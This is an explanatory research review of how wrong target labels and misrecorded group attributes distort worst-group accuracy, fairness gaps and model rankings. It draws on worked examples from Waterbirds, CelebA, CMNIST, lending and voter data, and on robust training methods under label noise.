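Wrong test labels can give the model with the lowest true accuracy the highest measured accuracy. A smaller version of this could happen in Waterbirds, where about 43 of the 642 test images recorded as waterbirds on land show landbirds. Suppose two models each get 85% of the 599 real waterbirds right. One has learned that meadowlarks are waterbirds, so it matches the 43 wrong labels and scores 86.0% on the recorded group. The other classifies all 43 landbirds correctly but scores 79.3%, because those answers are counted as errors. A later section covers how often test errors reverse the ranking of real models.

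The independence assumption can hold for one model and fail for another on the same data, as in CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the benchmark's makers deliberately flipped 25% of the labels and then chose each digit's colour to correlate with the resulting label. A network that recognised every digit would score about 75% on each group. Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for Group DRO. If its mistakes are independent of the flips and about equally common in both classes, its true accuracy is (73.1 − 25) / 50, or about 96%.

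ERM scored 3.4% on its worst group. The same calculation gives it a negative true accuracy, which is impossible, so its mistakes can't be independent of the label flips. An ERM network relies mainly on colour, and colour follows the recorded label rather than the digit. In a group where colour suggests a label other than the recorded one, the network's predictions differ from nearly every recorded label, whether or not that label is correct.

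Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reviews work on this problem going back decades. A 1987 analysis by Deneef found that the new test's measured accuracy is too low if the two tests err independently, and can be too high if their errors are positively correlated. Correlated errors are likely when both tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab.

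Obradović applies this to a rapid COVID-19 test that a manufacturer had compared with laboratory PCR tests. The rapid test missed 15.4% of people with a positive PCR result. But PCR also misses some infections. If PCR detects 90% of them and never gives a false positive, the rapid test detected 84.6% of that 90%, or 76.1% of all infected people. If it also missed everyone PCR missed, its true miss rate was 23.9%. Obradović also gives a lower estimate of 20%, which allows for the rapid test detecting some of the infections PCR missed.

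In this example, everyone recorded as infected was infected. The score is too high because PCR missed some infected people, who may have been the hardest to detect. The same could happen with blond men. If annotators overlooked those in dim photographs or with darker blond hair, the 180 who remain are easier to classify than average, and a model's score on them overstates its accuracy on blond men in general.

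### An experiment with flipped labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how label errors affect large and small groups. They treated the recorded labels as correct and flipped some of them at random. In one set of experiments they kept the model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels. In the other they flipped training labels, trained new models, and scored them all on the same unflipped test set.

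They used comments from CivilComments, credit records from a bank, and 2018 census data from California. The census tasks were to predict employment, public health insurance, and whether income was above $50,000 or above $25,000. They defined groups by sex or race and compared the largest group in each dataset with the smallest. For the tabular data they trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. For the comments they trained a ResNet-18 neural network on numerical summaries of the text.

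Their main metric was calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from how often it is right. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_B / n) · | accuracy in B − average confidence in B |, summed over the bins B,

where n_B is the number of predictions in bin B and n is the total. Flipping test labels changes the accuracy in each bin and leaves the confidence alone. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time has no calibration error, but with 10% of the labels flipped, its accuracy appears to be 86% and its calibration error 9 points. Flips can also hide a fault: a model that is 86% confident and right 95% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated.

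Adebayo and colleagues found that flipping test labels changed the calibration error by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest, on every dataset. On the census income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the error by at least 20%. Flipping training labels gave the same pattern, and flipping even 5% of them had a clear effect on the smallest groups. Overall, the percentage change was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Models with many parameters were less sensitive to wrong training labels than smaller ones.

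The training result arises because uniform flipping corrupts the same share of each group but leaves the model fewer correct labels to learn from in a small group. With 10% noise, a group of 100,000 keeps about 90,000 correct labels, while a group of 1,000 keeps about 900.

The test-time result is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues say it is to be expected because flipping even a few labels can dramatically affect a small group. But uniform flipping changes proportionally fewer labels in a smaller group, so the expected change in accuracy doesn't depend on the group's size. Small groups do vary more by chance, which could produce some large changes.

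Reporting percentage changes makes the comparison even harder, because they depend on the starting value. The paper also examines error rates. By the formula for groups defined by the attribute alone, 10% noise raises an error rate from 5% to 14%, an increase of 180%, but from 20% to 26%, an increase of only 30%. The group with the lower error rate therefore appears far more sensitive, whatever its size. Calibration error has the same problem, since a 2-point rise is a 100% increase from 2 points but only a 20% increase from 10. The results show that label noise produces unequal percentage changes across groups, but not that small group size is the cause.

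Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether training methods designed for noisy labels protect small groups. They turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, into a two-class task and inverted some images in each class to create two groups, with 30% of the images in the smaller one. They trained ResNet-18 with three methods: DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled; MEIDTM, which estimates how likely each image's label is to be wrong; and a loss function that limits the influence of wrong labels. The methods preserved the larger group's calibration when less than 25% of the training labels were wrong, but the smaller group's calibration worsened even at low error rates. The methods therefore helped the larger group more, though one altered dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

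The paper's last experiment tested a way to repair the training data. After 20% of the training labels were flipped, the method estimated which labels most affected a group's calibration, reversed the top 20%, and trained the model for one more pass. Calibration improved in every group, and most in the smallest. The paper also claims to prove that this method can't make a group's calibration worse, but the proof shows only that an upper limit on the calibration error falls. The error itself can rise while staying below the limit.

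None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy. They also defined groups by sex or race alone, so a flipped label never moved an example into another group. The results therefore can't show how much misplaced examples affect benchmarks such as CelebA, where mislabelling 1% of a large group can lower a small group's measured accuracy by 26 points. Adebayo and colleagues add that real label errors may do less damage to training than random flips.

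## How do wrong group attributes in the test set change the measured gap?

Wrong group attributes cause some predictions to be counted in the wrong group. If the attribute errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, they make the worst group look better than it is. When auditors infer race or gender from other information, the attribute errors are often related to the model's mistakes, and the measured gap can then be too large.

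### Recorded groups as mixtures

When some attributes are wrong, each recorded group is a mixture of true groups. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of a recorded group that truly belong to groups 1, 2 and so on, and let a₁, a₂ be the model's accuracies on those true groups. Then

measured accuracy = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + …, where the shares add up to one.

The formula assumes that, within each true group, attribute errors are independent of the model's mistakes. Each recorded group's accuracy is then an average of the true groups' accuracies, so measured worst-group accuracy can't be lower than the true value, even if attribute error rates differ between groups. Similarly, measured best-group accuracy can't be higher than the true value, so the measured gap between the best and worst groups can't exceed the true gap. These results ignore sampling error, which can push a small group's score below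 its true value.

With two groups, let α be the share of the recorded minority that truly belongs to the majority, and β the share of the recorded majority that truly belongs to the minority. Subtracting one average from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, derive this factor for a general class of fairness measures.

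Suppose 100 people in a test set of 1,000 belong to a minority, and 10% of the group attributes in each group are flipped. The recorded minority then contains 90 true members and 90 people from the majority, so α is 50%. The recorded majority contains 810 true members and 10 people from the minority, so β is 1.2%. The measured gap is therefore about 49% of the true one. If the model is 60% accurate on the true minority and 95% accurate on the true majority, its measured accuracies are 77.5% and 94.6%, and the measured gap is about 17 points instead of 35.

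For a minority share p and a flip rate e, the factor is p(1 − p)(1 − 2e) / [q(1 − q)], where q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e is the share recorded as minority. The table gives the percentage of the true gap that remains.

| True minority share | 1% flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 92% | 67% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 8% |

The measured gap shrinks mostly because some majority members are recorded as minority. In the example, if the only errors are 20 majority members recorded as minority, 83% of the gap remains. If the only errors are 20 minority members recorded as majority, 98% remains. The recorded minority is then smaller but still contains only true minority members, so its measured accuracy is correct on average.

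Even when the groups are equally large, the measured gap depends on how the errors are divided between them. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, proved that in this case a fixed number of errors shrinks the gap least if they all fall on one group, because the other group's members are all recorded correctly. The difference is modest, with 80% of the gap remaining if 10% of each group is misrecorded and 83% if 20% of one group and none of the other is.

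### Blond women recorded as men

In CelebA, where groups combine gender and hair colour, a wrong gender label can only move a blond person between the two blond groups. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a paper on a robust training method, reports 47.7% worst-group accuracy for ERM. Suppose this is the model's true accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set, and its accuracy on blond women is 95%. If 1% of the 2,480 blond women were recorded as men, about 25 women would join the 180 men, and the group's measured accuracy would rise to about 53% (109.6 out of 205).

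The real error rate may be higher than 1%. In their audit of CelebA, Wu and colleagues also checked the recorded gender of 500 photographs labelled male and 563 labelled not male. They judged 4.2% of the "male" labels to be wrong, and 0.18% of the others. At those rates, about 2.6% of the women in the test set would be recorded as men. If the same rate held for blond women, about 65 of the 180 recorded blond men would be women. About 62 of ERM's 86 correct answers in the group would then be on photographs of women, and its true accuracy on blond men would be about 21%.

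That is probably too pessimistic. The checkers saw cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen whole pictures with more clues to gender. Wu and colleagues also found conflicting gender records in only 12 of their 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs, although this comparison misses errors that both copies share.

High published scores limit how many non-blond men the recorded group can contain, but not how many blond women, since "blond" is the right answer for them too.

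### When errors are related to the model's mistakes

Attribute errors are independent of the model's mistakes if someone flips the attributes at random, which Lamy and colleagues suggest doing before releasing a dataset to protect people's privacy. They can also be roughly independent if the attribute is inferred from information that has little to do with the model's task. Awasthi and colleagues tested such a case with footballers from the video game FIFA 20. One network used a player's age and overall rating to predict whether his wage was above the median, and another used his name to predict whether he was English or German, with an error rate of about 25%. Among high earners, the true accuracy gap between the nationalities averaged 14 points, and the estimates based on predicted nationality were off by 8.3 points on average. For two equally large groups with 25% errors, the formula predicts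 that the measured gap is half the true gap, which would be an error of 7 points.

Annotators labelling photographs are less likely to make independent errors. A blond man with long hair may be easy to mistake for a woman, and an ERM model that uses signs of gender may also be more likely to call him blond. Suppose annotators recorded 20 such men as women and the model classified all 20 correctly. Leaving them out of the blond men would lower the model's measured accuracy on that group from 47.7% to 41.2%, so the attribute errors would make the worst group look worse.

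Awasthi and colleagues also show that the independence assumption fails on UCI Adult. They fixed one income model and trained seven classifiers to guess each person's gender, mostly from census features that the income model also used. The true gap between men and women in the income model's accuracy on high earners was 11.5 points. The seven classifiers gave estimates from 10.3 to 20.5 points, six of them too large, although all seven guessed gender with similar accuracy (83% to 84%). The least accurate classifier gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. The attribute's overall error rate therefore did not reliably indicate the error in the gap.

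### Race inferred from surname and address

US lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race except for mortgages, so auditors often have to infer it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *ℓBISG* (2026) describes as standard in many fields. It estimates a probability for each race from census data on the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, combined with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood.

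*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented lending example to show how guessing applicants' groups from where they live can exaggerate a disparity. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one. A low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

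The auditor misclassifies 30% of each group, which would have shrunk the gap to 16 points if the errors were independent of approval. But the people it misclassifies are exactly the members of the disadvantaged group who got loans and the members of the advantaged group who did not.

In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged group approved | Disadvantaged group approved |
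|---|---|---|
| High income | 70% of 70 | 80% of 30 |
| Low income | 20% of 30 | 30% of 70 |

The true approval rates are 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. With inferred groups, they become 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If the lender had instead approved 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group in both neighbourhoods, the errors would have been independent of approval within each group. The true gap would then have been 40 points and the measured gap 16.

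The same arithmetic applies to a classifier if we replace "approved" with "correctly classified". For example, a model might be more accurate in richer neighbourhoods because their records are more complete. Assigning race by neighbourhood would then exaggerate the accuracy gap between races.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. The public data have no surnames, so the team estimated the probability that an applicant belonged to each race from the racial make-up of their census tract, a small area used for counting the population. Two common ways of using these probabilities gave errors in opposite directions.

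One way to assign race from estimated probabilities is to assign a race only when its probability exceeds a threshold, and to drop everyone else. This overestimated the gaps in loan approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The Black and Hispanic applicants who remain mostly live in areas where their group predominates, and they had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. The overestimate grew with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants dropped from 6.5% to 63%.

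The other way is to count each person towards every group in proportion to the probabilities:

estimated rate for group g = Σ P(person i is in g) · yᵢ / Σ P(person i is in g),

where yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. This made the gaps too small. Everyone in a tract gets the same probabilities, so the method can't detect a difference between neighbours of different races, and in most tracts White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes fairness metrics in commercial use that weight people by probability in this way. They could understate gaps for the same reason.

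### Newer evidence on inferred race

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separate the effect of mixing from that of related errors. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with the average monthly car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. The table shows how much higher each group's average premium was than that of White voters.

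| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their true group, then grouped the voters by inferred race. This removes any link between errors in inferred race and individual premiums, and all three gaps shrink, as the mixture formula predicts. With the actual premiums, the link partly offsets the shrinkage for Hispanic and Asian voters and more than offsets it for Black voters. The link probably arises because postcode affects both the premium and the inferred race. This dataset probably exaggerates it, because voters of the same age and gender in a postcode all have the same premium.

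Inferring race from surnames can also cause related errors, because many women take their husband's name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred race with the reported race of more than 38 million voters in six southern states. The method was right for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. It did worst on women who had taken the name of a husband of another race. In North Carolina, some Asian women had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method was right for 13.5% of these women using their current surname and 40.1% using their earlier one.

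These women also differed politically from other women of their race, so losing them from the group changed the result. Estimates of the gender gap in party support among Asian voters nearly doubled, even with a method designed to correct for inferred race. Dasanaike gives a formula for this kind of bias, which also works for accuracy:

bias = δ · m(1 − m)(c_o − c_m) / [m·c_m + (1 − m)·c_o].

Here m is the share of the group that is often misrecorded, c_m is the chance that one of these members is recorded correctly, and c_o is the same chance for the other members. δ is the model's accuracy on the others minus its accuracy on the often misrecorded members. Suppose 13% of a group have a 14% chance of a correct record and the rest have a 62% chance. If the model is 20 points less accurate on the 13% than on the rest, the group's measured accuracy is about 2 points too high. If it is 20 points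 more accurate on them, the measured accuracy is about 2 points too low. The formula covers only members missing from the recorded group, so the effect of people recorded in it by mistake has to be added.

Evidence from lending is also mixed. *STRATA* (2025), which introduces another method for inferring race, cites findings that BISG often classifies people from racial minorities in affluent areas as White. That would tend to lower the minority group's measured approval rate and exaggerate the gap. But *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), which tested estimates on credit data with simulated surnames, found that most of the error came from overestimating the approval rate for Black applicants, which makes the gap look smaller. The direction of the bias therefore has to be checked for each dataset, using at least some people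 whose true group is known. A later section covers how to correct or bound the estimates.

Few of these studies measured accuracy, and none measured worst-group accuracy. Experiments that flip attributes don't necessarily supply the missing evidence. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, flipped the recorded sex for 10% to 90% of people but scored fairness with the original records, so their results show how wrong attributes affect the models, not how they affect the measurement.

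### How attribute noise differs from label noise

Independent attribute errors tend to make a model look better, while independent label errors make a good model look worse. The table shows this for the CelebA test set when 25 people are wrongly added to the 180 blond men. It uses the worst-group scores of ERM and Group DRO from *Correct-N-Contrast* as their true accuracies on blond men. The other accuracies are assumed to be 95% on blond women and 99% on non-blond men for ERM, and 94% on both groups for Group DRO.

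| Test records | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 47.7% | 88.9% |
| 25 blond women recorded as men | 53.5% | 89.5% |
| 25 non-blond men recorded as blond | 42.0% | 78.8% |
| Both errors | 47.8% | 80.4% |

The wrong genders raise ERM's score by almost 6 points because ERM is much better on blond women than on blond men. They barely affect Group DRO, which does about equally well on both. The wrong hair colours lower Group DRO's score by 10 points because it classifies nearly all of the 25 men correctly.

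With both errors, ERM's score is almost exactly right, although 50 of the 230 people in the recorded group don't belong there. Group DRO's score is still more than 8 points too low.

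## When does test-set noise change which model ranks first?

In the CelebA example above, wrong records lowered Group DRO's score by as much as 10 points, but it stayed far ahead of ERM because its true lead was 41 points. Models with closer scores can swap ranks, depending on the number of errors and how they are spread across groups and models.

### When the order survives

Label errors that are independent of the models' mistakes shrink the gap between two models on one group just as they shrink the gap between two groups. If a share e of the binary target labels are wrong,

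measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference.

When 20% of the test labels are wrong, a 5-point lead shrinks to 3 points. The better model still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

Label noise makes a lead harder to detect because it shrinks the expected difference between two models' scores but leaves the random variation in that difference about the same. Only the examples on which the models disagree can separate them, and noise doesn't change how many of those there are. At noise rate e, detecting the lead therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.25 times at 30%. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of a group and truly differ by 4 points. The expected difference is twice its standard error with about 250 clean examples, or about 690 with 20% noise, and CelebA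 has only 180 blond men.

If the attribute alone defines the groups and every group has the same label error rate, the ranking by worst-group accuracy also stays the same. Each model's least accurate group still has the lowest measured accuracy, and the model with the higher true worst-group accuracy still ranks first. If label error rates differ between groups, the ranking can reverse only when each model is more accurate than the other on at least one group.

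### When one group has noisier labels

Suppose model A is 90% accurate on group 1 and 75% on group 2, while model B is 80% accurate on group 1 and 78% on group 2. B has the higher worst-group accuracy, 78% to A's 75%. The table shows what happens when some of group 1's test labels are wrong and all of group 2's are right.

| Wrong labels in group 1 | A on group 1 | B on group 1 | A's lowest score | B's lowest score | Ranks first |
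|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 78% | B |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 75% | 77% | B |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 75% | 74% | A |
| 20% | 74% | 68% | 74% | 68% | A |

A takes the lead once about 8% of group 1's labels are wrong. At 20%, both models score lowest on group 1, although both are truly more accurate on it than on group 2. The ranking then depends on group 1, where A really is better. If 20% of the labels were wrong in both groups, A would score 65% and B 66.8%, so B would still rank first.

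### When group attributes are wrong

Random attribute errors can reverse the order of the same two models. Suppose every target label is right and group 2 is the minority from the earlier example, with 100 people in a test set of 1,000. If 10% of the attributes are flipped, half of the people recorded in group 2 come from group 1. A then scores 82.5% on the recorded group 2 and B scores 79%. These are each model's lowest group scores, so A ranks first. Flipping just over 3% of the attributes would be enough to put A first. If the groups were equally large, it would take 23%, because fewer of the people recorded in group 2 would come from group 1 at the same error rate.

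As with label noise, errors in group attributes can't make a model rank below another that it matches or beats on every true group, because each recorded group's accuracy is an average of the true groups' accuracies.

Test-set noise can change which model ranks first when the target label helps define the groups. Suppose model C is more accurate than model D on both blond men (85% against 83%) and non-blond men (98% against 90%). Suppose also that CelebA's 180 blond men are labelled correctly, but 75 non-blond men are wrongly recorded as blond and added to that group. C matches 153 of the 180 correct labels and about 1.5 of the 75 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy on the group is 60.6%. D matches about 149.4 and 7.5, which gives 61.5%. D ranks first because it mistakes more non-blond men for blond, and those mistakes match the wrong labels.

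### When one model has learned the errors

As the Waterbirds example with the meadowlarks showed, a reversal can also happen within a single group if one model reproduces more of the wrong labels than another. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give the condition for two classifiers on a binary task. Let D_b be the share of examples that only the better model gets right, and D_w the share that only the worse model gets right. Let q_b and q_w be the probabilities that the recorded label is correct on each of these sets. Then

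expected measured lead = (2q_b − 1)·D_b − (2q_w − 1)·D_w.

The better model keeps its measured lead if the labels are at least as accurate on the examples only it gets right (q_b) as on the examples only the worse model gets right (q_w), and both accuracies are above one half. Suppose the first set is 6% of the test data (D_b) and the second is 4% (D_w), a true lead of 2 points. If 95% of the labels are correct in both sets, the measured lead is 1.8 points. But if the worse model has learned the annotators' errors, many of the wrong labels will be on examples that only the better model gets right. If q_b is only 70% while q_w stays at 95%, the better model appears to be 1.2 points behind.

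Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that may have benefited in this way. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged a label as suspicious if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with it. Reward models, which score how good an answer is, typically agreed with 38% of the wrong labels, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78%. If such labels made up 5% of a benchmark, the extra agreement would add 2 points to the model's score. The model may have seen benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which from its answers.

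### More labels or better labels

A benchmark's makers can spend a fixed budget on labelling more examples or on collecting several labels for each one. To find the more accurate of two models, Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per example is best if the budget is large enough and the condition on q_b and q_w holds. (They also assume that majority votes improve the labels about equally in both sets.)

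Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured lead from 60% to 79% of the true lead, a factor of 1.32. Labelling three times as many examples once each instead cuts the random variation by a factor of 1.73, which helps more. The proof covers only large budgets, but single labels also did better in a numerical search of nearly five billion smaller cases.

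The advice can fail for worst-group accuracy. If single labels leave 20% errors in group 1 and none in group 2, model A will tend to rank above model B however many examples the test contains. With five independent labels per example in group 1, the majority label would be wrong only 5.8% of the time, and B would rank first again, with a measured worst-group accuracy of 76.5% to A's 75%. Three labels per example would not be enough to restore B's lead. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for cases where unlabelled examples are costly, which is likely for a rare group such as blond men.

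### Evidence from corrected and simulated labels

The best-known study of test-label errors is Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets, then had five paid workers check each flagged example (or a sample, for the two largest datasets). They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% for ImageNet, and 10.1% for QuickDraw (doodles). Experts also checked ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, and the errors they found raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%.

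When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the ImageNet labels, the ranking of 34 models stayed largely unchanged. But the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 images that had a wrong label and a clear correct one. NASNet, a large network, matched the wrong labels most often (19.6%), so it ranked first on these images before the correction. The much smaller ResNet-18 matched them least often (6.5%) and ranked last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first with 82.4% accuracy and NASNet came 29th with 66.3%.

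The mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to change the overall ranking. To simulate noisier data, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random. Once the originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the set, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still ranked higher on the original labels.

The 9% figure depends on which versions of the networks are compared. The paper lists two copies of ResNet-50, and the one from the same software library as ResNet-18 scores 8.7 points below ResNet-18 on the mislabelled images. If that copy led by 6 points on the correctly labelled images, a typical gap between these two networks, ResNet-18 would not overtake it until mislabelled images made up about 41% of the test set. The 1,428 images may also be unrepresentative of all the errors, because a ResNet-50 flagged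 them and was unlikely to flag errors it had learned itself.

Later work found larger ranking changes on a benchmark with many more errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one subset of BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries. They corrected the errors in 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and rescored 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

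With only 100 examples, CHESS's lead could be partly luck, but sampling error probably doesn't explain the overall change in ranking. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples agreed well with the ranking on all 1,534 (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order) but poorly with the ranking on the corrected 100 (0.32). Some corrections may have changed the question as well as the answer, in which case the systems were doing a different task after correction.

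A few wrong labels can change which model ranks first when the leading models are nearly tied. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three dictionary experts review suspicious labels in a test where models choose the meaning of a word in a sentence. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best models now score about 95%, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable.

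Rankings can also stay accurate under heavy noise. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) simulated annotators judging six AI systems of known quality. When 40% of the annotators were adversarial, rankings based on majority votes were still 98.8% accurate, which appears to mean that 98.8% of pairs of systems were in the right order. In a separate test with systems of similar quality, the figure was 96.9%. A method that estimates each annotator's reliability raised these figures to 99.8% and 97.6%. The rankings used overall scores, and the simulated annotators apparently did not favour particular systems, so their errors mostly shrank the differences between the systems' scores.

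*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, reports a similar result. Its 1,000 simulations randomly flipped the judge's verdicts, at rates based on observed disagreement and at higher rates. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975. The paper notes that systematic errors could still affect the ranking.

No published study appears to have injected errors into test labels or group attributes and measured how often rankings by worst-group accuracy reverse. Robustness researchers usually corrupt the training data, as Jo and colleagues do. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports another such experiment that flips up to 40% of the labels in a held-out part of the training data and leaves the validation data unchanged. Training noise can also reverse rankings, but by changing the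 models.

*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) flips group attributes in three tabular datasets, possibly including the test data. The method it proposes ranked first at every noise level. But the paper scores methods by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, rather than by worst-group accuracy.

### Sampling error

A ranking can also be wrong because the test set is small. A larger test set reduces this problem but makes a reversal caused by label noise more certain. The table shows how often model A would rank above model B, which is truly better, if their mistakes were unrelated.

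| Test examples per group | All labels correct | 20% of group 1's labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 30% | about 90% |
| 2,000 | about 1% | almost always |

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much sampling error affects worst-group scores. They studied prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for instructions that improve a language model's answers. They compared a starting prompt with 36 others on CivilComments and 33 others on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are ten genres of text. The groups within each test set were almost equal in size. Each prompt's score was its lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) in any group.

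Each test set was randomly resampled 4,000 times. For the median prompt on CivilComments, the group that was worst in the full test set was still the worst in only 47% of the resamples, compared with 91% on MultiNLI.

The worst group on CivilComments also varied by prompt. It was comments mentioning white people for 26 of the 37 prompts, Black people for five, LGBTQ people for five, and Muslims for one. Comparing two prompts by their lowest score can therefore mean comparing them on different groups. If one group's labels are noisier than the other's, that could easily change which prompt ranks higher.

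Marchenko and Somov also split each test set into random halves 100 times. For each difference between prompts that was statistically distinguishable in one half, they checked whether it had the same sign in the other.

| Score | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Average over groups | 89.0% | 97.1% |

Few pairs of prompts had a distinguishable difference in their worst-group scores to begin with, only 0.5% on CivilComments and 5.3% on MultiNLI.

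Dividing the data into more groups makes differences harder to detect. On MultiNLI, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt when Marchenko and Somov scored them on the whole test set. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and compared the lowest group scores, the typical number of significant improvements fell to zero.

The minimum of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, because the lowest-scoring group is likely to have been unlucky. Marchenko and Somov estimate this bias at 1.3 points on CivilComments and 0.1 on MultiNLI. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found a similar effect on Waterbirds and CelebA for coverage, which is how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one. Even after they calibrated each group separately, the lowest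 of the four groups was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the group average, about the gap expected from chance alone.

This bias lowers a model's score more when its accuracy is similar across groups. With 200 correctly labelled examples per group, B's expected score would be about 77.2%, not 78%, because either group could have the lower measured accuracy. A's would stay at about 75%, because its worst group is far below the other.

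Resampling can reveal sampling error but not label errors, because every resample reuses the recorded labels. With 2,000 examples per group and 20% of group 1's labels wrong, resampling would show model A ahead of model B almost every time.

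## What do wrong training labels do to robust training methods and their ranking?

Wrong training labels do the most damage to some of the methods meant to protect small groups. Many of these methods find the examples that an ordinary model gets wrong and give them more weight. Most of those examples come from minority groups when the labels are clean, but many are mislabelled when the labels are noisy.

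### Minority examples and mislabelled examples both have high loss

Suppose a network classifies the Waterbirds training images by their backgrounds alone. If every label is right, the network is wrong about the 240 images where the background doesn't match the bird, and these are the images a robust method should emphasise. Flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves 216 of these errors and adds 456 on majority images whose labels no longer match their backgrounds. About two-thirds of the network's errors are then on mislabelled images, and with 30% noise the share rises to 89%.

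Several robust training methods use a model's errors to select or weight training examples. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, adds many copies of the examples it misclassified, and trains a second network on the enlarged data. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with weights that grow with each example's loss. SELF refits the last layer on only the misclassified examples with the highest loss. RAD trains a deliberately simple classifier, then refits the last layer with extra weight on the examples that classifier got wrong.

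Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested how label noise affects this way of choosing examples. They started from a network trained on clean labels, flipped some of the labels in half of the validation data, and refitted the last layer on that half. They used the other half, which stayed clean, to choose settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

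| Method | What it gives more weight | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | small groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | errors of a simple classifier | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | the largest errors | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

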